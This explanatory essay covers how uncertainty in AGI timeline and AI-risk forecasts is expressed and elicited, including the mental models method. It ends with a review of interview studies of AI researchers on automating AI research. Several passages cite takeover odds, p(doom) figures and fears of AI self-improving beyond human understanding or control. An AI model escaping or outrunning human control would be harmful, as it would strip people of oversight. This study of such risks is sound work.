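# How experts, policy professionals and the public represent uncertainty in forecasts of AI timelines and risks

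## Forecasts, uncertainty and mental models

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) come mostly in two forms. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated capability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most mental work. A risk forecast is a probability that AI will cause some harm, up to human extinction. People in the field call their own probability of the worst outcomes their "p(doom)".

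Forecasts of AI timelines and risks cannot draw on a long record of similar cases, so they rest on the forecaster's beliefs. Researchers study these beliefs through elicitation, a structured procedure in which people state their beliefs in words, diagrams or numbers. Published forecasts often give only one year or one percentage, which is a small part of what the forecaster had in mind.

### Two forecasts

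In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, said in a magazine interview that AGI could arrive within two to three years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* compares this with his earlier estimates of five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030 in May 2026. The dates come without probabilities, and "could arrive" is consistent with either a 90% or a 15% chance. 2028 might be the year Hassabis considers most likely, the midpoint of his expectations, or the early end of their range. He has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, so a listener cannot be sure how much of the statement is a forecast and how much is a warning.

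A month earlier Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, had written that AI could kill all humans. He wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His forecast includes a number, a time limit and an event whose occurrence would be hard to dispute, but it has no upper bound, so 11% and 60% both fit. Hubinger called the risk from existing models low and worried about later ones that might improve themselves, but he did not explain how they would kill everyone, MyJoyOnline reported.

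Hubinger also attaches no condition to the 10% figure. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, but hopes the world will do better. The 10% and 50% figures may not conflict, since a takeover need not kill everybody and Hubinger's figure does not assume the fastest possible race.

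### A probability spread over years

Somebody who is unsure when AGI will arrive can do better than name a year. They can share out 100 percentage points among the possible years, giving more to the years they find likelier and keeping some back for "never". The result is a probability distribution. Here is one for an invented forecaster:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that AGI has arrived by its end |
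|---|---|---|
| Up to 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 35% |
| 2033–2036 | 15% | 50% |
| 2037–2045 | 20% | 70% |
| 2046–2070 | 20% | 90% |
| After 2070, or never | 10% | – |

The median is the year by which the running total reaches 50% (here, 2036). The 10th percentile is the year by which it reaches 10% (2028), and the 90th percentile is the year by which it reaches 90% (2070). The forecaster puts 80 of their 100 points between those two years.

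This distribution is lopsided, with the 10th percentile 8 years before the median and the 90th 34 years after it. The most likely single years are 2029–2032, which get about six percentage points a year, compared with fewer than four for 2033–2036. So the same person could truthfully answer "around 2030" when asked for the most likely year and "2036" when asked for the median. An average year can't be calculated because the distribution includes "never", which has no date.

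Another forecaster might have the same median, 2036, but a 10th percentile of 2033 and a 90th of 2040. The two would seem to agree in a headline that printed only medians, but the first gives AGI a one-in-ten chance by 2028 and the second gives it much less.

In spring 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of repeated surveys, asked its members how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that it happens and, if it does, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A person who held exactly those views would put the chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75). That person's overall median would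 fall between the two years, so it would be misleading to shorten the result to "experts expect AGI by 2050".

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2019) gives a rough ranking of nine ways to express uncertainty, ordered by how precise they can be. A full probability distribution ranks highest, followed by a summary of a distribution and then a range. Verbal hedges rank lower, and silence and outright denial come last. On this scale, LEAP's three years and their percentages are a summary of a distribution, and Hassabis's "two to three years" is a range.

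### Where the uncertainty comes from

Even a full distribution does not show why it is wide. Four things can widen it, and a coin toss illustrates most of them. Before the toss, the result is uncertain because of chance. Once the coin has landed under somebody's hand, the result is fixed and is uncertain only because nobody has looked. The probability of heads is one half in both cases. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that a little more knowledge shifts this figure, since a coin that starts heads up lands heads about 51% of the time, and that suspicion about the person who supplied the coin can change it much more, since the coin may have two heads.

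Uncertainty about chance events is called aleatory uncertainty. For example, an earthquake or a war could cut the supply of advanced chips for years, and no amount of study today would reveal whether that will happen. What counts as chance depends on what people can currently predict, so better seismology would move some earthquakes out of this category.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that somebody could obtain, at least in principle. For example, laboratory staff know how capable their unreleased models are and outsiders do not, so an insider's probability distribution on this point ought to be narrower. Most forecasts mix this kind of uncertainty with uncertainty due to chance.

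Forecasters may be unsure which model of the world is right. Present methods may lead to AGI if companies keep adding computing power, or they may stall until somebody finds a different approach. A forecaster might give each view an even chance, and expect AGI around 2030 under the first and around 2060 under the second. The resulting distribution has two peaks, and its median falls between them, in years when AGI is relatively unlikely under either view.

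Experts' ranges often leave out doubt about whether the model itself is right. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which experts estimate how much language models would add to various risks. For each quantity in a risk model, an expert gives a best guess and a confidence interval. The interval covers what the expert does not know within the risk model, but excludes chance variation in the quantity itself. If the risk model omits the way the harm actually happens, the total risk estimate can be far off even if every expert answered well.

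**Vagueness about the event.** Van der Bles and colleagues remark that counting tigers first requires an unambiguous definition of a tiger. AGI is much harder to define. In September 2026 Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, called it premature to declare that AGI had been achieved, although executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently made that claim, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. More forecasting will not settle a disagreement about whether AGI already exists. "Doom" is also ambiguous. Some people use it to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

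Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, that some, but not all, of the disagreement about AI timelines comes from differing definitions. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both turn out right, because one is forecasting when a capability first exists and the other when it changes the economy. Yet people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they share a definition. Different models of the world could explain this remaining disagreement.

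### The same number for different reasons

Three hypothetical forecasters each put the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 10%, and all think it could happen only after AGI.

Three people can give the same 10% chance of AI catastrophe for different reasons. Anna thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by the forecast's deadline and a 12.5% chance of leading to catastrophe if it does. Ben thinks AGI has only a 20% chance of arriving by then, but a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe if it does. If AGI arrived tomorrow, Anna's forecast would rise to 12.5% and Ben's to 50%. Carla's 10% comes entirely from doubt about which model of AI is right. She gives a one-in-ten chance to a theory that implies disaster is nearly certain, and thinks the risk is negligible otherwise. Strong evidence about that theory would move her forecast close to zero or close to 100%.

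A probability can also rest on very little evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", Axios reported. Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish the probability itself from indirect uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the quality of the underlying evidence. A forecaster might give a probability of one half both to a coin landing heads and to AGI arriving by some date, but thousands of past tosses support only the first.

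Experts and the public may understand the same p(doom) figure differently. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while in ordinary life almost nobody would accept a 10% risk when flying. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), the engineer Jake Gold argues against giving such figures because lay people take Hubinger's for an expert estimate, when it comes from prior belief and judgment, not data. He does allow that the numbers can help people compare and revise their beliefs. Gold is right about the missing data, but the figure is still informative, because a person who says 10% believes something different from a person who says 0.01%. Listeners lack the reasoning they would need to check or dispute it.

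### Mental models and influence diagrams

In psychology, a mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, used to explain it and to predict what will happen. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* describes mental models as sets of causal beliefs. They simplify reality, so they can be incomplete or wrong, and they change with experience. They are also linked to what people want done. In one climate change study that the paper cites, people's beliefs about the cause predicted which remedy they preferred.

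Risk researchers began studying mental models because numbers alone had not served audiences well. *The Pesticide Risk Beliefs Inventory* recounts that earlier approaches assumed audiences had no prior knowledge and needed only quantitative estimates. But people always have some picture of a risk already, and they interpret new numbers in light of it. Someone who imagines AI as a tool that criminals might misuse will interpret a 10% estimate differently from someone who imagines it as an agent that might escape control.

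Nobody can observe a mental model directly. One way to get part of it onto paper is an influence diagram, a drawing of factors joined by arrows, in which an arrow means that knowing one factor helps predict the next. Take four factors: regulation, computing power, better algorithms and the date of AGI. One person might draw these arrows:

- regulation → computing power
- computing power → better algorithms
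- computing power → date of AGI
- better algorithms → date of AGI

Read as a set of beliefs, this means that rules on chips or data centres affect how much computing power developers have, and that more computing power brings AGI closer. It would do so by letting researchers run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and by making larger systems possible.

The arrows that the person left out matter as much as the ones they drew. There is no arrow directly from regulation to the date of AGI, so in this person's view, anyone who already knew the state of computing power and algorithms would learn nothing more about the date from reading the law. Another person might add that arrow because they think a government could forbid a training run however many chips the company owned. Both might still forecast 2036, but a new law that banned large training runs and left chip supplies alone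 would change only the second person's forecast.

A diagram without numbers on its arrows does not show whether a factor speeds up or slows down AGI, or by how much. It also contains only what the person thought to mention.

### Who forecasts, and who has to decide

Four groups matter most here. AI researchers build or study the systems and know the technology first-hand, but Sarma and colleagues note that no expert has a track record on AGI. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, though mostly on other subjects. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes them as the people with the best record on geopolitical events. Policy professionals are officials, advisers and analysts who make or inform public policy, and the public is everyone else.

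These groups overlap. Christiano, for example, is an AI researcher who was also head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. Surveys also define "experts" differently. LEAP's expert group includes industry leaders, policy researchers and economists as well as AI scientists, so its results are not the views of AI researchers alone.

These differences matter because people act on forecasts. In *Communicating scientific uncertainty*, Fischhoff and Davis (2014) warn that decision makers may put too much or too little faith in the science when scientists communicate uncertainty badly. They also note that what people need to know depends on the decision they face. Someone waiting for a signal to evacuate before a hurricane needs to know how likely the storm is to hit, while someone working out how to regulate a new technology needs to know how it works in order to come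 up with options. Sarma and colleagues observe that knowing there is a 20% chance of some AI event does little to help an official judge whether a given policy would change that chance. What an official can do also depends on the source of the uncertainty. Officials can fund research to fill in missing knowledge and define terms whose meaning is in doubt, but they can only prepare for events that depend on chance. In 2024 war games cited by Sarma and colleagues, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

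## The mental models method and its use on scientific uncertainty

The mental models method is an established way to compare what the public believes about a risk with what experts know. M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed it in the 1990s to write better leaflets about hazards such as radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses. In *Our Mental Models Approach*, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) complain that people who write about risks typically ask technical experts what the public should hear, then pass the draft around the office for approval. If readers miss the point, they say, the writers may decide that the readers are stupid or hysterical. Researchers using the mental models method instead find out what the audience already believes and write about how it differs from what experts know.

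### From an expert diagram to a tested message

Researchers first review the scientific literature, consult a panel of experts and draw the result as an influence diagram. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff give the example of an arrow from age to severe COVID-19 in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023). The diagram pools knowledge from several sciences, so it may not match any one expert's mental model. It leaves out anything irrelevant to the audience's decision. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin note in *Informing public perceptions about climate change* (2017) that people who want to cut their emissions need different facts from people who want to protect their homes from floods.

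Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) write in *Mental Models Interviews* that researchers must mostly finish the diagram before they plan the interviews, because it determines which topics to cover. But the interviewer keeps the experts' ideas and vocabulary out of the conversation for as long as possible. Bostrom's climate interviews in the early 1990s, for example, opened with "Tell me all about the issue of climate change." After the opening question, the interviewer asks the person to say more about whatever they have raised. The interviewer brings up specific topics or asks what the person means by a term only when the person has nothing left to add.

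Interviewers ask specific questions last because those questions can teach people things they didn't know. *Assessing what to address in science communication* (Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, 2013) describes interviews about smart meters, which utility companies were installing so that they could charge more for electricity at peak hours. When interviewers asked only what people had heard about the meters, people were pleased, because they expected advice on which appliances used too much power. An early question about peak pricing would have revealed what the meters were for, and the researchers would never have discovered the mistake. For the same reason, interviewers do not correct errors or supply a word when somebody is searching for one, which specialists in the subject find particularly hard. Group discussions are a poor substitute for individual interviews because people tend to hold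 back beliefs that the others do not share.

At least two coders then go through the transcripts independently and compare them with the diagram. They are looking for four things:

- **Present.** The person mentions a concept that is in the diagram.
- **Missing.** The person never mentions it. In interviews about childhood vaccination, people said that a vaccine protects the child who gets it, but left out the protection that a community gains when most of its members are vaccinated.
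- **Wrong.** The person contradicts the diagram. Many people thought that radon contaminated a house for a long time, when owners can readily fix the problem.
- **Outside.** The person raises something that the diagram lacks. In Kenya, researchers studied why farmers rejected a chemical dip that disinfects poultry carcasses. They learned that shoppers feared the chemicals, which the experts had not known.

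Coders often disagree about such judgments. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom regard 70% agreement as relatively good when the coding scheme is complex.

After the interviews, researchers run a survey to measure how common each belief is. The interviews come first because a questionnaire can only ask about beliefs that its writer has thought of. In Bostrom's interviews, people expected any environmentally friendly act, including recycling, to help against climate change. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin remark that the survey that followed would probably not have asked about such acts if the interviews had not exposed the confusion. Interviews also supply wording that people understand. Engineers use "100-year flood" to mean a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year, but Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom report that the public takes the phrase to mean something more likely and more predictable.

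Usually 10 to 15 interviews are enough. Researchers have to transcribe and code each 30- to 90-minute interview, so they stop once new interviews no longer bring up new ideas. A rough calculation shows why this happens so early. If one person in five holds a belief and would mention it, the chance of hearing it at least once in 12 interviews with randomly chosen people is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. For a belief held by one person in twenty, the chance is only 46%. A dozen interviews will therefore catch most of the common beliefs and miss about half of the rare ones. They give only a very rough estimate of how common a belief is. If 4 of the 12 people mention it, the 95% confidence interval for its share of the population runs from about 10% to 65%. A survey of 1,000 people would narrow that to about three percentage points either way.

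The last step is to draft a message and test it. Members of the audience read the draft and say aloud whatever comes to mind, experts check that the simpler wording is still accurate, and ideally a randomized trial compares the message with an alternative. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review based on searches in February 2014, found more than 100 papers that had used the method, of which only 12 had designed and tested a message. All 12 reported some benefit, but only five reported assigning people to messages at random. The researchers also often wrote both the message and the quiz about it, which favours the message. The most convincing result concerns the behaviour of young women who were shown a video about sexually transmitted diseases. They learned no more than women given a book or a brochure, but those given the book or brochure were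 twice as likely to be diagnosed with such a disease.

### Where New Zealanders think uncertainty comes from

Most mental models studies ask people about a hazard, but a team in New Zealand asked about scientific uncertainty itself. *Differences in perceived sources of uncertainty in natural hazards science advice* (Doyle, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) compares three groups among the 31 people the team interviewed between late 2020 and mid-2022. Eleven were scientists, with both a science degree and a job in science. Ten were "science literate", with one but not the other, including planners, policy analysts and emergency managers. The other ten, the lay public, had neither.

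The interviewers asked, "Thinking about natural hazards science, where do you think uncertainty comes from?" They did not define uncertainty. Participants wrote their answers on sticky notes, on paper or on an online whiteboard, and grouped the notes that seemed to belong together. They could then name the groups and draw lines between any they thought were connected. The researchers had no expert diagram, so they compared the participants' maps with each other instead of marking them right or wrong.

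| Average per person | Lay public | Science literate | Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 22.3 | 21.5 | 18.2 |
| Groups of notes | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Lines between groups | 2.2 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| Minutes taken | 24 | 28 | 27 |
| Pauses | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

The scientists wrote the fewest notes but drew about three times as many lines as the lay participants. Every scientist drew some. Four of the ten lay participants said their groups were "all related", two gave no links, and one connected everything to a group called "fear". Doyle and colleagues conclude that people with more scientific training have a more organized mental model of uncertainty, even if their training is unrelated to natural hazards. They also say the scientists were more confident and paused less when asked to group notes and draw lines. The overall count of pauses does not support this, since the scientists and the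 lay participants averaged the same number.

The difference in the number of lines is large but hard to interpret. The groups were small, they were not random samples, and some lay participants made complex maps. A missing line on these maps is also weak evidence of what the person believes, unlike a missing arrow in a finished influence diagram. Doyle and colleagues point out that people who left out a line had not said that there was no connection. When the researchers made a combined map for the lay group, they added links based on remarks such as "all related", so some of its many lines came from them rather than from the participants.

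Vocabulary may explain part of the gap. In the last part of the same interviews, the team asked how science works, and all three groups broadly agreed on its basic steps. Doyle, Thompson and colleagues, in *Communicating natural hazards science advice* (2025), suggest that lay people often understand these steps intuitively but need help putting them into words. If so, a map with few lines may come from somebody who sees the connections but cannot explain them.

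The groups did use different words. All three mentioned a shortage of data. The scientists also mentioned measurement errors, information missing from models and limits on computing power. The lay participants did not mention models, and talked more about safety and what was beyond their control. Only the lay group's combined map had a separate heading for trust, which covered the scientist's reputation, the research institute's independence and political influence on the results. The other groups mentioned some of these under different headings.

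People in every group blamed human beings and institutions as well as nature. Doyle, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Where does scientific uncertainty come from, and from whom?*, analyse the first 25 interviews, before the team recruited six more lay participants. Sixteen of the 25 named funding. Money decides which hazards scientists study, so some subjects end up with little data. Participants also named:

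- **Scientists.** They disagree, and some play safe. One planner thought that scientists gave cautious advice because they feared lawsuits and bad press.
- **The media.** Journalists quote scientists on opposite sides, and the audience cannot tell whom to believe.
- **Communicators.** A policy writer had given up on the phrase "1/50" for a flood or storm, asking, "Is it in terms of timing? Is it in terms of size?"
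- **The public.** Nobody knows how people will respond to a warning, or whether repeated false alarms will teach them to ignore it.

Many participants struggled at first to define uncertainty, and some could not define it without using the word itself. Listing its sources helped them. They did not see uncertainty only as a problem. Several said that science always involves it and that they wanted scientists to be open about how much there is and where it comes from.

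Other interviews in New Zealand suggest that officials want more specific information about uncertainty. In *From scientific models to decisions*, Dhungana, Doyle and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 scientists who build or use hazard and climate models, and 15 decision-makers in emergency management. The scientists traced uncertainty to data, assumptions and model design, and often expressed it as a statistical distribution. The decision-makers wanted to know what it implied for their plans, and one asked, "What does that actually mean?"

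These findings are about earthquakes and floods, and may not apply in the same way to AI. But they suggest that listeners may doubt a forecast for reasons unrelated to the forecaster's own uncertainty, such as who paid for the research and what the speaker stands to gain. When the head of an AI laboratory says that AGI could come in two to three years, giving a wider range of dates would not address those doubts.

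### An illustration with an AI timeline

Mayer and Bruine de Bruin (2014), in *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications*, discuss how to adapt the method to emerging technologies. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff list uses from soil management to pandemic disease, and AI forecasts are not among those they name. Interviews with AI researchers and diagrams with probabilities attached each use part of the method. The following example shows how the whole sequence might work. **It is an illustration, and the diagram, the interview and the survey questions are all invented.**

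A panel of AI researchers wants to explain what affects the date of AGI, meaning here AI that matches people across most mental work. They agree on these arrows:

- investment → computing power
- computing power → date of AGI
- training data → date of AGI
- better algorithms → date of AGI
- AI that does AI research → better algorithms

An interviewer asks a member of the public, "Tell me what you think will happen with AI." After some encouragement to go on, the person says:

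> "It'll get as clever as us in the end. But it only knows what the programmers type in, so that takes time. They're building those huge data centres, which must speed it up. If people stop trusting it, though, they won't use it, and then it'll never get there. I'd say twenty years."

The coders compare this with the diagram:

| What the person said | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres speed it up | Present | Matches the arrow from computing power to the date of AGI |
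| It only knows what programmers type in | Wrong | Systems learn from training data, and nobody enters the facts one by one |
| It will never get there if people stop trusting it | Outside | The diagram has no factor for public trust |
| Nothing about investment, better algorithms or AI that does AI research | Missing | All three are in the diagram |

"Twenty years" gets no code because the diagram has no dates. But someone who saw only that number would miss the most useful finding in the interview, which is that this person expects slow progress because they imagine people building AI by typing. If they learned how training works, their forecast might change a great deal.

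If several interviewees say something like "An AI system can only know facts that its programmers have typed in," the researchers put that statement in the survey, in words close to the ones the interviewees used. Respondents mark it as true, maybe true, don't know, maybe false or false. An explanation for the public can skip the point if 3% of respondents think the statement is true, but should probably start with it if 40% do.

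The remark about trust is harder to handle because the researchers would have no agreed answer to mark it against. The survey could still measure how common the belief is by asking whether people agree that "if most people stopped trusting AI, it would take longer to get as clever as us." The panel might decide that the belief is reasonable, since customers who lose trust stop paying and investors may then spend less on computing power. In that case, the panel should add the missing arrow to the diagram.

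### When the experts disagree

*Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* acknowledges that the method assumes the experts' diagram is more accurate than the public's mental models. This is reasonable for radon, because scientists can measure the gas before and after the owner fixes the house, but nobody can check a forecast of AGI in this way.

In the invented interview, how well informed the person appears depends on which experts are on the panel. Suppose the panel had consisted of economists who doubt that AI can do much to speed up its own development and think that progress depends on money from customers. Their diagram would include public trust and leave out AI that does AI research. The person's remark about trust would then count as present, and their silence about AI research would no longer count as a gap. The typing mistake would still count as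 wrong, but the person would appear better informed without having said anything different.

So the problem affects some parts of the diagram more than others. Experts who disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive can still agree on how developers train today's systems, and researchers can fairly use that shared knowledge as a standard. But if half of the experts would remove an arrow from the diagram, researchers would be taking one side in an expert dispute if they called its absence a gap in public knowledge.

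Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin partly address this problem. They argue that on a contested topic, the panel must include experts with opposing views, who should be able to speak in confidence so that they need not worry about breaking with their colleagues. This prevents one camp from drawing the diagram alone, but the panel must still decide which arrows to include. If it keeps every arrow that any member wants, a person can be counted as missing factors that most experts think are irrelevant. If it keeps only the arrows that everybody accepts, the diagram may lack the factors that make forecasts differ.

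Interviews with the public can correct some mistakes in the expert model. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff would add factors that people raise and, if necessary, bring in scientists with the missing expertise, as the Kenyan case suggests. This helps when the experts have overlooked something, but not when they have all considered an arrow and disagree about whether it belongs in the model.

Another option is to draw a diagram for each main school of thought and code every interview against all of them. The researchers could then report whether a belief is wrong on every diagram or on only one. The coding takes longer, and someone has to decide how many schools there are. This approach also suits an audience that wants to know which experts it already agrees with.

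A single diagram of the disagreement would probably serve most audiences better. It would mark each arrow as agreed or disputed and explain each dispute. For disputed arrows, coders would record which side the person took and whether they knew there was another side, instead of judging whether the person was right. The gap for the person in the example would then be not knowing that experts disagree about whether AI will speed up AI research. Somebody who confidently predicts AGI in three years because AI will improve itself could have the same gap.

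Researchers must still decide whose disagreement counts. If they give every view held by someone with a doctorate its own mark, they risk the false balance that Doyle's team warns about in media coverage of science, where a few dissenters can look like half of the field. But leaving out small minorities may exclude the people who turn out to be right. Researchers can at least publish how they chose the experts and how many of them supported each arrow, so that readers can judge the standard for including views as well as the experts' answers.

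## What interviews with AI researchers show

The two invented panels in the last section disagreed about one arrow, from AI that does AI research to better algorithms, and real researchers disagree about it too. If AI systems took over building better AI systems, each generation might arrive sooner than the last, so a forecaster's view on this can move their date for AGI by years. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports what 25 researchers said when asked how automating AI research might go.

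### The 2025 interviews

The team invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who accepted, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They found seven participants through papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement" and eight through workshops at two large machine learning conferences. The other ten came through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations (snowball sampling). Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies, which develop the most advanced models, and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

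The interviewer had 14 core questions, on how AI would speed up research, what companies would do with the resulting systems and what the risks were. None asked for a date or a probability, so the study has no median year for AGI to compare with the surveys. The interviewer defined certain terms when they first came up. An "intelligence explosion", for example, meant AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needed people. The study's own term, ASARA (AI systems for AI research and development automation), meant systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models.

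Severin Field, the first author, read the transcripts and developed codes for recurring ideas. The team also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort participants into categories on four questions, including how clear the path to automated research looks and how serious a risk it is.

### Where the forecasts part

Seventeen participants described roughly the same sequence. AI tools would first make researchers faster at programming, then take over whole parts of a research project while people chose the direction, and finally run complete research cycles on their own. One researcher at a frontier company thought a model that was really good at coding would already be most of the way to doing machine learning research.

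*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), a later account for general readers, describes two separate disagreements beyond this point of agreement. One is whether AI could keep improving itself past the human level, and the other is whether that would be good or bad. A p(doom) figure combines the two, since someone might give a low figure either because they doubt runaway improvement or because they expect people to keep setting the goals.

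Participants also disagreed about how hard the last stage is to reach. Of the 21 who gave a clear view, 12 expected current scaling trends to continue until AI could match the labour of human AI researchers. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, but one PhD student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because even experts cannot recognise such ideas in advance.

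Participants in 16 interviews mentioned something that could limit progress. Eleven interviews covered computing power, which some participants treated as an engineering problem and others as a physical barrier to explosive growth. Five participants mentioned data. A researcher at a frontier company instead proposed a threshold, the point at which a model can evaluate its own answers and no longer has to wait for people to do it. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI could generate plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

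Participants gave reasons that can be checked against later evidence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) reviews the evidence on several of these limits. It describes the evidence on computing power as mixed. Data looks like less of a problem for AI research than for biology, since AI agents can quickly test a change to a program and learn from the result. In some situations, AI systems already predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. Participants who doubted automation only because AI couldn't judge ideas now have a reason to expect it sooner, while those worried about computing power have much less reason to change their forecasts. The review's authors include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, who have unusually good information but also a commercial interest in the subject.

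### Frontier companies and universities

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research. Academics varied more in their views, and several named major obstacles. All the interviewees from frontier companies reported regular internal discussions of self-improving AI, while a PhD student said that an academic who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

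Participants offered three explanations for company researchers' greater confidence. Believers are more likely to join the companies, company staff have repeatedly seen models beat expectations, and companies have investors to impress. Outsiders should move towards the company researchers' view if the confidence comes from having seen more, but not if it comes from sceptics never applying or from optimism raising money.

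The interviews cannot settle this, though the four former employees provide weak evidence. They saw some of the same progress from inside the companies and no longer work there, and their views on the path were mixed. But four people is a very small sample, and some may have left because they already disagreed. Seniority could also explain part of the gap, since five of the nine academics were PhD students and all the company participants were research scientists.

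### Twenty of 25

In the study, 20 of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen of the 25 expressed doubts about explosive growth at some point, so at least 11 people did both (20 + 16 − 25), and the 20 should not all be read as predicting an intelligence explosion.

A person can think an event fairly unlikely and still put it near the top of a list of risks. Many of the worries also don't depend on an intelligence explosion. Fairly quick progress would be enough for automated research to amplify other AI risks, a concern Field and colleagues found in 18 transcripts, or for AI to develop faster than people could understand or control it, a fear they found in 17.

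### Earlier interviews

Three earlier projects asked related questions. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks. According to *Interviews*, the website that presents the results, 92 of them were randomly selected from submissions to two leading conferences. Gates asked them whether and when AI might be able to replace all current human jobs, and what they thought of arguments that such AI would be dangerous.

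Seventy-three of the 97 researchers said at some point in their interviews that AI of this kind would arrive. Among those 73, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later than that, while 28% gave a very wide range. The figures add up to more than 100% because some gave more than one answer. The interviews predate the release of ChatGPT, so their estimates are of historical interest only.

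Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers which parts of their work AI could take over in the next five years. Two predicted that AI agents would write and run experiments from plain-language instructions, two expected only modest help, and the other four were in between. Although they disagreed about how soon AI would take over their work, all eight expected it to take over coding and debugging before it could form hypotheses or interpret results.

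Two years later, Chan and colleagues report that some staff at leading companies delegate all their coding to AI, so the two optimists were closest on that point. How wrong the pessimists were about productivity is less clear. Field cites Anthropic's report that its engineers write eight times as many lines of code as they would without AI tools, but Anthropic thinks they probably aren't eight times as productive.

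Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson left aside the question of when automation would come and asked how much difference it would make. In March 2024 they told five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of each worker, all thinking 30 times as fast as a human. Computing power for experiments would grow only at its usual rate. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gives their answers:

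| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Speed-up of AI progress as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% faster | 3 years of progress in 2 years; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years of progress in 18 months |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 60 years of progress in 3 years |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years of progress in under 4 months; 10 in 3 or 4 years |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years of progress in 1 year; 10 in 1 or 2 |

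All five researchers expected 900 times as much thinking to speed up progress by far less than 900 times. Most said the main bottleneck would be the time it takes to run experiments on limited computing power. Forethought summarises the overall speed-up as 2 to 20 times, but the researchers disagreed about whether it would grow or shrink as progress continued. Researcher 1 expected it to grow from 1.5 times over the first three years of progress to 3 times over thirty, while Researcher 4 expected it to shrink from 10 times over three years to about 3 times over ten. One interviewee expected diminishing returns once researchers had made the easy improvements, and another expected a new paradigm that would give the extra workers more to explore.

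### What an interview adds to a number

In the survey that Owen took as a starting point, AI researchers' forecasts for the automation of their own work ranged from years to centuries. Owen hoped that interviews would explain why. The two pessimists may have expected much the same AI capabilities as the other participants but doubted that these would speed up their research. In a survey, they would have given low figures for the speed-up, and a reader would probably have concluded that they expected weak AI. One sceptical participant argued that researchers come to understand a new experiment partly by writing the code for it. A record score on a coding test would therefore do little to change this person's forecast.

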